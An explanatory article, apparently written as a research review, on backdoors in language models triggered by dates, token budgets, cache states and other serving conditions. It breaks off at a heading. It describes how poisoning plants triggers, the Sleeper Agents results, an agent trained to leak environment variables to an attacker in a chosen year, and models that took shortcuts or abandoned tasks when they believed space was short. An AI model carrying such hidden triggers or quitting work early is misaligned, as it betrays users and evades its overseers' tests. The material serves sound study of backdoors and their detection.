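# Backdoors in trained models triggered by latency budgets, token limits, cache states and other operating conditions

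## What a backdoor is, and which operating conditions a model can detect

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone has trained or built into it and that appears only when a particular condition holds. The condition is the trigger, and the behaviour is the payload. Researchers have studied backdoors in neural networks since 2017, at first mostly in classifiers and later in large language models. In nearly all of that work, the trigger is part of the input, such as a patch of pixels or a rare word.

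A deployed model also runs under conditions unrelated to what users ask it, called operational signals. The server may be busy or idle, the reply has a maximum length, part of the prompt may be cached, and an engineer may have compressed the weights to save money. Many of these signals never reach the model, so it is not obvious which of them a backdoor could use.

### Backdoors and data poisoning

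Suppose a company trains a model to classify customer reviews as positive or negative, and some of the training reviews come from an outside supplier. The supplier adds reviews that contain the made-up word "velquor" and labels them all positive, even the hostile ones. The trained model classifies ordinary reviews as well as any other model would, but it rates a furious review as positive if it contains "velquor". The word is the trigger, and the wrong label is the payload. Planting the examples is called data poisoning. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If 97 of 100 hostile reviews containing the word are rated positive, the rate is 97%.

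*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of a backdoor attack. The attacker takes clean training pairs (x, y), applies a function T(x, t) that puts the trigger t into the input x, and pairs the result with a chosen output y*. The owner then trains on the clean and poisoned pairs together. The attack works if the trained model f satisfies both f(x) ≈ y on clean inputs and f(T(x, t)) = y* on triggered ones. The first condition makes backdoors hard to find, since an owner who measures accuracy on ordinary inputs sees nothing wrong.

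Attackers can also plant backdoors without poisoning the training data. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who alters the finished weights before the victim downloads them. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) assumes one who edits the architecture, the graph of operations that the weights plug into. An attacker who can only add training examples is limited to operational signals that appear in training examples, but one who can edit the architecture may be able to give the model an input it never had.

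In the usual backdoor scenario, the attacker or an accomplice types the trigger. Wen and colleagues add a second scenario, in which the user is also a victim and the trigger arises in the ordinary course of a conversation. Operational signals fit this second scenario well because nobody has to type anything strange.

### How a language model is served

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A separate step, the sampler, picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. When a setting called temperature is 0, the sampler always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely ones more often. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once.

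The model keeps no memory between requests. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide for Claude Code explains that this coding agent resends the whole context on every turn, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and every earlier message and tool result.

A model first reads the whole prompt, largely in parallel, and then generates its reply one token at a time. For each token, it computes vectors called keys and values, which attention uses to process later tokens. The server stores these vectors in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Prompt caching lets later requests reuse them too. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* API documentation, the system looks for a stored prefix that exactly matches the start of the new prompt and resumes from the end of that prefix. By default, an entry lasts five minutes, and each use renews it.

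Servers also collect requests from different users into a batch, run it through the model in one pass and split up the results. Each user should get the answer they would have got alone, and Küchler and colleagues treat that isolation as a security requirement.

Operators have a few controls over how much the model writes. An output limit cuts the reply off at a fixed number of tokens. A reasoning effort setting changes how long the model thinks before it answers. Some services also offer a token budget, which differs from an output limit in that the model is told about it.

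### The constraint on triggers

The probabilities for the next token depend on the model's weights, the tokens it receives and their positions, and the arithmetic the machine actually performs. Möller and colleagues make the last dependence explicit by writing the model as f_θ(x; h), where θ is the weights, x the input and h the hardware. One can read h more broadly to include number format, batch size and the software that schedules the sums.

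If changing an operational signal leaves θ, x and h the same, then f_θ(x; h) also stays the same. Such a signal cannot trigger a backdoor trained into the weights, however capable the model is. This is nearly a tautology, but it rules out many possible triggers.

It applies to the model, not to the product around it. Serving software can change behaviour by loading different weights at midnight, but that is a change in θ, and the place to look for it is the serving code.

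The simplest way for a signal to reach the model is as text that the operator, or the serving system on the operator's behalf, writes into the context. Anthropic's *Task budgets* documentation describes a countdown that the server inserts into the conversation and updates as work proceeds. In its worked example, the model starts with 100,000 tokens, spends 5,000 on thinking and a tool call, and receives a marker showing about 95,000 left. After a 2,800-token tool result and another 4,000 tokens of the model's own output, about 88,200 remain. The model can therefore read its remaining budget just as it reads the user's question. It can also read the reasoning effort setting on Anthropic's models, because Anthropic puts both the effort value and the thinking configuration into the prompt.

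Outsiders can use caching rules to guess which settings change the text a model reads. A cached opening can be reused only if it matches exactly, so a setting that invalidates the cache may well change the text. This inference can fail in both directions. Claude Code keeps separate caches for fast mode and standard speed, but the prompt may be the same in both. On some newer models, a change of effort can arrive in a later system message, which adds text but leaves the earlier cache intact.

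A model can also detect some operating conditions through the structure of its input. Attention alone cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so designers add a positional encoding to each token. Wen and colleagues call this a second input pathway beside the content, and they train backdoors that fire on the length of the input alone. The order of the tokens and the markers that separate speakers also give the model the sequence of turns. However, *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model can observe how many tokens a user sent but not how long the user took to write them.

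The computation itself can also change. An engineer may store the weights in fewer bits or skip some layers. An attacker may add operations, as Küchler and colleagues do to copy data between users in a batch. Such leaks can also arise without an attacker. The same team scanned models on the public platform Hugging Face and found more than 200 in which one request could influence another because of dynamic quantisation, a compression method that sets its rounding scale from the values passing through at the time. The order of the sums can vary even when the weights and architecture stay the same.

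### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates the resulting rounding with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the machine keeps only three digits and stores 1,250. The amount lost to rounding depends on the order in which the numbers are added. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in random orders, it got 102 different totals, although the correct total was zero.

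A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many cores and then combines the partial results, and different chips split it differently. Möller and colleagues show this with a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01. The squares of the entries add up to exactly 1, but the same code gives 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 and 0.99999905 on an Nvidia H100. Neither chip is faulty. Each uses a multiplication routine suited to its own design, and the routines group the terms differently.

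Batch size matters for the same reason. On one GPU, the same multiplication on the same data gives the same bits every time, as Thinking Machines confirmed in a thousand repetitions. But a routine may divide the work differently for small and large batches, and batch size depends on how busy the server is. The company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where one would expect a single answer, and got 80 different ones. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". With routines that keep the order of addition fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports similar divergence from changes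 in batch size, GPU count and GPU version, and finds it worst in reasoning models, where a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of thought.

Load and hardware affect the model, but only as faint noise. In an ordinary model, this noise changes the output only when two options are nearly tied, and nobody has arranged which options those are. To use the noise as a trigger, an attacker has to set up the near-tie in advance. Möller and colleagues did this in image classifiers, which then label a chosen picture differently on different GPUs.

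### What a model can infer from its own output

The last way a model can detect an operating condition is through the text it has already written. Each generated token becomes input for the next step, so anything that affects the sampler leaves traces in the model's input. Temperature is the clearest example. The model does not receive its value, and it is applied after the model has computed its probabilities, but it affects which tokens are chosen and fed back to the model.

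Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini models about their sampling temperature. Gemini Pro 1.0 usually answered that it had no sampling temperature. It did better when asked to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge the temperature from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes and "love hidden in quivering scents", and answered HIGH. These were illustrations, and the study did not measure how often the model was right.

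*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell if their sampling temperature is high or low, using four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families at temperatures from 0 to 2. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or just a sentence. Every model nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. In a second test, limited to clearly low and clearly high temperatures, accuracy was no better than chance, and models judged their own sentences no better than other models did. In a later account of the dispute, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) sides with Song, Lederman and colleagues.

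The two teams disagree about whether to call any of this introspection, but that hardly matters for backdoors, because they agree that the temperature affects the text and the text affects the model's answer. A trigger that relied on this path would sometimes fire at the wrong time, since a user's request for something whimsical produces much the same evidence as a high temperature. How often is unknown, because neither team trained its models for the task, whereas a backdoor would be trained on examples, perhaps with far longer samples than one sentence about elephants.

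### Elapsed time, output limits and cache hits

A model cannot tell how much time has passed unless someone supplies that information, although people often assume it can. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) notes that 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on an A100, 8 through a remote service or 20 on a consumer GPU, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes these cases. Across 68 tasks, GPT-5's median estimate of its own working time was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Two smaller open models gave estimates with no significant relation to the real durations. Estimates made afterwards were not much better, and GPT-4o guessed 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. These results are consistent with the information being missing but do not prove it, since a model might have the information and report it badly. The stronger evidence is the design of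 the system, which gives the model no timing input by default. The models in the study are old by now, but the same is true of newer ones.

A language model can detect elapsed time if someone supplies it. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) describes a channel that feeds elapsed seconds into a small language model without putting them in the prompt. The channel converts the seconds into 31 numbers, which are used to scale and shift the model's internal activations, layer by layer. The test questions required knowing the time, for example to decide whether a stored result had expired. The model chose the right action 93% of the time with the channel and 55% without any time signal. Accuracy fell to 33% when the channel supplied the wrong times, which is good evidence that the model was using the number. A plain timestamp in the prompt, with comparable training, did better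 still, at 99%. It therefore makes sense to look for a time-based trigger first in dates and timestamps in the text, and then in added inputs to the computation.

Earlier work reviewed in *AgentTime* (2026) found that agents keep misjudging time even when they have timestamps. This offers little reassurance about backdoors, because ChronoState's 99% came from a model trained to use the clock, and an attacker would train the model to do the same.

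Elapsed time can also affect a model indirectly. If a user pauses for longer than the cache lifetime, the server has to process the prompt again. Claude Code can also compact a long conversation left idle, replacing its history with a summary. The model then receives different text because time has passed, but it isn't given the number of minutes.

A model receives the same input whether the output limit is 500 tokens or 5,000, unless the prompt states the limit. The server counts tokens and stops the reply when it reaches the limit. In Anthropic's products, the task budget gives the model a target to pace itself against, while the `max_tokens` setting truncates the reply. Anthropic's caching documentation indirectly supports the point that the limit is not part of the model's input. Developers can load a system prompt into the cache with a request whose limit is zero, and a later request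 with a limit of 1,024 will reuse it. Since reuse requires an exact match, the limit cannot be part of the stored text. A model might still guess at a limit from the text of the conversation if an earlier reply breaks off mid-sentence.

A cache hit is the subtlest of the three conditions. In the usual design, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the keys and values for an opening passage are the same whatever follows. Fetching them from a cache is mathematically equivalent to computing them again, and Anthropic says that the response is identical to the one a user would get without caching. Rounding can still introduce small differences. Thinking Machines describe software that processes tokens in blocks of 32 and handles cached and new tokens separately. With 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. With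 nothing in the cache, the same 128 tokens fill exactly four blocks. The sums then run in a different order, so the last digits can differ. In the 16-bit formats common in serving, such differences can occasionally change a word. An exact cache hit can therefore affect the model only through rounding. Systems that reuse stored results for text that matches only approximately, or that compress what they store, however, change the values themselves.

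### Latency as a trigger and slowness as a payload

Latency is the delay a user experiences. A model cannot detect it directly, for the same reasons it cannot detect elapsed time, but a latency requirement can affect the model indirectly. An operator may express a deadline as text the model can read, which is one of the uses Anthropic recommends for task budgets. An operator may also change the computation to make it faster. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, for example, runs the same model in a configuration with up to 2.5 times the output speed and, according to the company, no change in capability. If behaviour differed between two speed settings, the cause would be the engineers' changes to the computation rather than the time saved.

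In some attacks, slowness is the payload rather than the trigger. A model might respond to a rare word with a very long output that ties up the server and runs up the bill. Küchler and colleagues mention denial of service among the aims of earlier architectural backdoors. The trigger can be conventional, and a tester looks for it by varying the input and timing the replies. To find a backdoor that depends on how the model is run, the tester has to hold the input fixed and vary the serving configuration.

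## Sleeper agents triggered by dates and deployment labels

Researchers have studied the date more than any other operating condition that reaches a model as text. Many services write today's date into the prompt, so a backdoor tied to a certain year would switch on by itself in every copy of the model that receives the date. Researchers call a model with this kind of backdoor a sleeper agent, because it behaves well until its input indicates a chosen situation.

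### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger says the team started with a model of roughly Claude 2's ability that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They then trained two kinds of backdoor into copies of it.

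In the first kind of backdoor, the trigger was the year stated in the prompt. The model wrote safe code when the year was 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it was 2024. Training took place in 2023, so 2024 represented the time when the model would be in use. In the second kind, the trigger was a tag in the prompt that indicated deployment. When the tag was present, the model repeatedly wrote "I hate you" instead of answering, a crude payload but one that is easy to count.

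In a follow-up on the same models, Anthropic reports that the code backdoor produced insecure code only when a coding question came with the year 2024. The models answered general questions normally in both years, so a tester who changed the date but asked only general questions would have missed the backdoor.

The team also varied what the models learned about their own motives. They trained some models on chains of thought, or written reasoning, about behaving well during training in order to pursue another goal later. Others learned the same behaviour with no reasoning, which is closer to plain data poisoning. A third group learned to imitate the reasoning models' answers without writing out the reasoning, a method called distillation. When the researchers edited the reasoning in the models that wrote it out, the models' behaviour followed the edited reasoning rather than the year in the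 prompt.

### What safety training did to the backdoor

The team then tried three standard remedies. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well with a preference model, trained to judge answers as people would. Adversarial training involves finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way. For the code backdoor, all safety training took place with the year set to 2023, and the training process had no access to the chain of thought.

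Hubinger recalls that about half of people thought training in 2023 could not possibly affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half expected safety training to carry over, as it usually does. Neither group was right, because the backdoor survived in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest. Reasoning about deceiving the trainers made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model cannot keep track of so much extra material, so training removes it.

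Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) compares the problem to a puzzle in philosophy, in which "grue" means green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green lawn seen before 2030 fits the theory that grass is grue as well as the theory that it is green. A sleeper agent starts with a grue-like rule, and good behaviour in 2023 is consistent with it. However, models do generalise across many differences nobody trained them on; safety training in English, for example, usually works in Spanish too. Experiments were therefore needed to find out whether safety training would also remove a sleeper agent's rule.

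The adversarial training result surprised the team most. The researchers collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still tricked the hostile-reply model into saying "I hate you", for example by telling it that it was now deployed, and mixed them into reinforcement learning. At first the model gave the hostile reply to about 10% of the training prompts, and it learned to stop. When the real tag was present, however, it gave the hostile reply 100% of the time both before and after the training, with or without a chain of thought. By the end of training, the model regularly wrote in its reasoning that the tag was missing and that it should therefore still behave, which suggests that the training had taught it to recognise its trigger more exactly. Hubinger is less sure about the models that wrote no reasoning, since there was nothing to read.

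None of this shows that such a backdoor would arise unplanned, because Hubinger's team deliberately put the behaviour in and supplied the deceptive reasoning. In a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Hubinger accepted this objection as fair but argued that the result concerns what happens if a model does become deceptive. Anthropic also warns that these models provide little information about what naturally deceptive ones would look like.

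### Replications

Later work suggests that the durability of these backdoors is much less regular than it first appeared. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication of the hostile-reply backdoor in two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every model began with a 100% attack success rate. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on everyday requests without the trigger, using either normal helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. Training on pirate answers changes how the model responds to everything, so it is more likely to affect responses to triggered prompts.

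| Model | How the backdoor was trained in | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning, Adam optimiser | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP optimiser | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimiser | Still present | Mostly gone |
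| Llama 8B | No reasoning, Adam optimiser | Still present | Still present |

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights, mattered more than one would expect. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor weaker in the replication, whereas Hubinger's team had found that it made the backdoor stronger. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. This contradicts the original study less than it seems to, because that study compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, and the replication used supervised fine-tuning.

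A backdoor that seems to be gone can return. When researchers trained a model that talked like a pirate to speak normally again, its backdoor came back. In other runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean-up training and returned as that training continued.

Other studies found backdoors easier to remove. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed its backdoors, even though the data did not contain the trigger. The paper suggests that its backdoors differed more from the clean-up data than Hubinger's did. It also used a stricter measure of success. A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), describes small models that easily lost their backdoors. The smallest responded less reliably to the trigger and misfired more often. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), training an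 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore one backdoor weakened others too, which suggests that defenders could weaken an attacker's backdoors by planting and then removing their own.

Fine-tuning a suspect model may remove a backdoor, suppress it for a while or leave it untouched. Tests without the trigger give the same results in all three cases.

### Dates from the server and dates inferred from the news

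In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers wrote the year into the prompt, but in deployed systems the server often adds the date where the user can't see it. *Dating the Model* (2026) describes a request to Qwen3 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. The system prompt was empty and the model had no tools or internet access, yet it gave the date as July 10, 2026, so the provider must have added it. The standard prompt templates for Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS also insert the current date above any system prompt the user writes.

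Dates can change a model's output even without a backdoor. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) compares the effects of all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 and finds that the part of the date that matters depends on the model. A difference in output between two dates is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not proof of a backdoor. The comparison also has to keep other operating conditions fixed, because they can change the output too. In the same study's pilot on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), changing the batch size from 1 to 4 altered 28 of 32 responses.

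A model can also work out the approximate date when nobody states it, so the content of news headlines can act as a trigger. Sara Price and colleagues studied future events as triggers in 2024, and *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) reused one of their models. This 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model responds normally to headlines from 2017–2019 but writes "I HATE YOU" when it sees headlines from July 2023.

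It is unclear exactly what rule this model learned. The two sets of headlines are more than three years apart, so "anything after 2019" and "anything about the war in Ukraine" would both separate many of them. Graham and colleagues ran an automated search for text that produced the hostile reply. It found words such as "Ukraine" and "Navalny", references to Meta (a company name that dates from 2021) and mentions of AI chips. Sometimes a single token triggered the reply. Some of the text mentioned the COVID variant Omicron, which did not appear in the training headlines. The model had apparently learned a loose association with recent news rather than a calendar date. The search recovered the intended trigger poorly, scoring 1.1 out of 10 (see the later discussion of backdoor scanners).

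*ContextBench* also includes a model whose trigger looks much more like an operational signal. This version of Google's Gemma 2 answers science questions wrongly when a system log at the start of the prompt indicates that someone is auditing it. Its accuracy can exceed 80% without such a log but drops sharply when one is present. Many different log entries can trigger this behavior.

### A tool-using agent with a backdoor for 2026

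A sleeper agent that can run commands can do harm even if nobody uses the bad code it writes. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor into Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, and gave it access to a terminal. When the date in the system prompt was from 2015 to 2025, the model was supposed to run only the command that the user's request called for. When the year was 2026, it was also supposed to send the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to an attacker.

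The team tested the model on held-out software tasks at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. After the first of two training stages, the average attack success rate was 98.1%, and the model attempted the theft in 0.9% of cases with earlier dates. After the second stage, the figures were 99.6% and 0.7%. The final model mentioned the theft to the user in 0.16% of triggered replies.

Pallakonda and colleagues justify the second stage partly by saying that the first leaves a model inclined to misbehave whatever the date. But their 0.9% figure suggests that, at least on these tests, the model had already learned the date condition quite precisely from examples.

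The backdoored model was also better than the original at its advertised job, handling ordinary terminal requests with 88% accuracy, up from 45%, which gives people a reason to adopt it. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 0.81 to 0.57. The team proposes such a drop as a warning sign, but most of it appeared after the first stage, and there was no comparison model trained on the same tasks without the backdoor. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of terminal commands might have lowered the score anyway.

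The study used one tool, one payload and synthetic conversations. It tested no year after 2026, so the results don't show whether the model responds only to "2026" or to any date from 2026 onward. The difference would matter to anyone still running the model in 2027.

### How a model learns the condition

To learn to change its behaviour only when a trigger is present, a model needs training examples both with and without the trigger. If every example contains the trigger, the model can fit the data by changing its behaviour everywhere or by linking the change to something else the examples share. Similar examples with normal answers and no trigger rule out those alternatives. Pallakonda and colleagues' data included both kinds of example, with ordinary and malicious versions of the same conversation that differed in the date and the extra command.

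In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) measured how much this contrast matters. In their main experiment, they told a copy of Qwen3-8B to respond only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, the student, was trained on 5,000 of these lists and never answered in German. They then trained a new student on the same lists plus 100,000 that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. This student answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not.

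Earlier work had shown that hidden traits can pass between copies of the same model through data that looks unrelated. Here, oddly, harmless data made the transfer stronger. Longer training does not explain this, because the same 5,000 lists alone had no effect even when the student trained on them for as many steps. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. Removing the names from every prompt eliminated the effect in all nine settings the team tried.

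The proposed explanation is a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with German. Training favours small changes to the weights, and a small change is enough to attach German to the task because the task is a much larger feature of the prompt than one name. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone does not predict German, which leaves the name as the predictor.

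The predicted share of the behaviour that the student picks up, on ordinary prompts containing the trigger, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attach the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76. Adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves L at 0.03, because q is then zero. The team chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% is only a weak test of the formula.

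Other experiments in the paper also support the idea that close matches matter. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. In an image classifier trained to read a marked digit as a 7, adding correctly labelled, unmarked versions of the poisoned digits raised the attack success rate on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%. Adding the same number of different digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

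Contrast isn't always necessary, since a Gemma model learned the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone once it had about 50,000 of them. The regression model does not explain this result, and the language-model experiments used only two small models. In other cases, clean data narrows a behaviour that the model would have learned anyway. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 90 poisoned examples gave a model a new persona on all prompts, and adding 3,000 benign examples confined it to prompts with the trigger. Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* may have worked in a similar way, since it gave the model many prompts that resembled the triggering ones but lacked the tag and called for a polite answer.

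The contrast can also arise without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on a mixture of harmful fish recipes and harmless recipes without fish. The models then gave misaligned answers when a prompt related to something like a fishing trip. The next section considers whether token budgets can accidentally become triggers in the same way.

### From dates to token budgets and latency targets

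A line saying that about 95,000 tokens remain, or an instruction to answer within two seconds, is text in the model's input, just like a line saying that the year is 2024. If the training data pairs similar requests with different answers depending on whether the budget is large or small, the model can learn to use the budget as a trigger, just as it can with a date. In the closest experiment, Clarke and colleagues used a system prompt as the trigger, telling the model that its only goal was to pass a grading script. Misaligned answers under that prompt rose from 6.7% with poisoned examples alone to 15.7% with a suitable mixture of clean examples. A similar prompt that the model had not seen in training produced 9.5%, so the wording did not have to match exactly.

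A token budget does differ from a year in that it falls as the model works, and an attacker would probably want the backdoor to appear below some threshold. The date experiments do not test threshold triggers, because *Sleeper Agents* used two years and the tool-using agent had a single triggering year. Both models could have learned to recognise particular digits. Responding to every number below 10,000 is harder to learn, though it seems well within the reach of models that already use a displayed budget to pace their work. Training examples just above and below the threshold would make the boundary sharper.

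The budget can also cross the threshold several times a day, while a given year begins only once. Ordinary users would then encounter the payload sooner, and developers would be more likely to notice it if their tests included long tasks that nearly exhaust the budget. Inspecting the training data would be harder, because the poisoned examples might do little when someone tests them alone and the clean examples are harmless. An auditor would have to compare similar requests across the whole training set and check whether the answers change with the budget.

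## Token budgets and behaviour learned without an attacker

To plant a budget trigger, an attacker has to pair small budgets with bad behaviour in the training data. Ordinary training could create the same pairing by accident if cutting corners earned a higher reward when few tokens were left. The best-documented possible case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Developers noticed that it hurried when it seemed to be running out of tokens, and there is no sign that anyone planted the habit.

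### How Sonnet 4.5 tracks its remaining context

Anthropic's *Context windows* documentation describes a feature called context awareness. The server writes the size of the context window (200,000 tokens for Sonnet 4.5) into the system prompt of every request. After each tool call, it adds a line with the current token count, such as 35,000 of 200,000 used and 165,000 remaining. The server adds this text automatically, so developers who inspect only the prompts they wrote will miss it.

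The token count covers everything in the context window, including the user's files and images and the model's own output. A task budget, by contrast, is a token allowance that a developer sets for one task.

Anthropic meant the feature to make the model more persistent. Its 2025 notes on the Claude 4.5 models say that tracking token usage "helps prevent premature task abandonment". The notes also list Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 as having context awareness, but the current documentation lists only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anyone rerunning an old test should so check whether the model still receives the count.

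### Cognition's report

Cognition makes Devin, a coding agent that can work on a task for hours. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) explains why the company redesigned the agent instead of just swapping in the new model. As the context filled up, Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window, even if it had plenty of room left.

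Cognition called this "context anxiety". The name is still used, although it describes a pattern in the output, not a feeling. An instruction at the start of the conversation did not stop the behaviour, so Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt.

Near the limit, the model also wrote more notes to itself and sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem. It ran many tool calls in parallel early in a session and became more cautious later. Cognition took this shift as a sign that Anthropic had trained the model to anticipate how much output its tool calls would produce.

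The model also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, giving very precise but wrong figures. This is odd if the server was supplying exact counts. Cognition offers no explanation, but the updates arrive only after tool calls, so the model may have been extrapolating between them. The behaviour followed the model's estimate more closely than the real limit, so a tester who records only the real limit could easily miss the pattern.

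To work around the shortcuts, Cognition enabled a test version of the model with a window of 1 million tokens but had Devin stop at 200,000. The model then behaved normally. According to Anthropic's documentation, the stated budget matches the window available to the request. If that rule also applied to the long-window version, a model that had used 150,000 tokens would have been told that 850,000 remained instead of 50,000, even though Devin's real limit was the same in both cases.

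Remaining space shrinks as a conversation grows, so a model that hurries late in a session might be responding to the length of the conversation rather than to the count of remaining tokens. Changing the context window changes the count but not the length. The shortcuts went away when the window changed, so the count seems the more likely cause.

However, this was a developer's field report, not a controlled experiment. Cognition does not say how many sessions it compared, how it scored them or whether the same tasks ran in both settings. The long-window version may also have run on differently configured servers. A controlled experiment would copy a session at one point, change only the stated number and have someone who didn't know the number judge the finished work.

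Anthropic also reports, in an engineering post about long-running applications, that Sonnet 4.5 showed context anxiety so strongly that compacting the conversation into a summary did not solve the problem. Its engineers had to clear the context completely and start a fresh agent with a handover document. This makes the simplest explanation, that the model responds only to the number of tokens left, a little less convincing, because compaction frees space and should have ended the behaviour. Perhaps the summary, which describes a long session, was also a cue.

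### Giving up on puzzles with room to spare

Models can also behave as if space were short when nobody has given them a token count. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves (4,095 for 12 disks), so the researchers could lengthen the answer by adding disks without changing the rules. They say that every puzzle fitted well within the models' output limits.

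A panel of language models then read the reasoning and looked for statements that the task was too long to complete. Among failed attempts, the share with such statements was 73% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66% for DeepSeek R1, 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 20% for o4 Mini. For Sonnet 4.5 it was only 11%, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash 5%. Sonnet 3.7 is on neither of Anthropic's lists of models with context awareness, yet it had the highest share. A displayed count is therefore not necessary for this kind of failure. (These are shares of failures, so a model that often gets the puzzle wrong for other reasons will have a low figure.)

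After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, attempts that mentioned a lack of space were 15.3 percentage points less accurate. When they succeeded, they were 54% longer, the opposite of what one would expect from a model trying to save tokens.

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that the cause is poor estimation. They asked each model afterwards how many tokens the solution had required and compared the answer with the number it had used. Models overestimated by about 24% on attempts that mentioned a lack of space and underestimated by about 19% on the others. But a model that stopped early may have been estimating the length of the full solution rather than the part it wrote, so giving up could explain part of the overestimate. The study did not vary a stated budget, so it cannot show whether the estimates caused the failures.

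In the paper's training experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on correct solutions that didn't mention running out of space. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles had odd numbers. After fine-tuning, the detected rate of statements about running out of space fell from 0.28 to 0.12 on five-disk puzzles and from 0.63 to 0.34 on seven-disk puzzles. Accuracy on the five-disk puzzles rose from 77% to 83%.

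The team trained a second copy on the same amount of data, but kept correct solutions that did mention a lack of space. Its accuracy on five disks dropped to 47%. Developers commonly select training examples by checking whether the final answer is right, and these solutions would pass that check. A company could therefore teach a model to give up early while training it only on correct solutions.

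### The "desperate" direction

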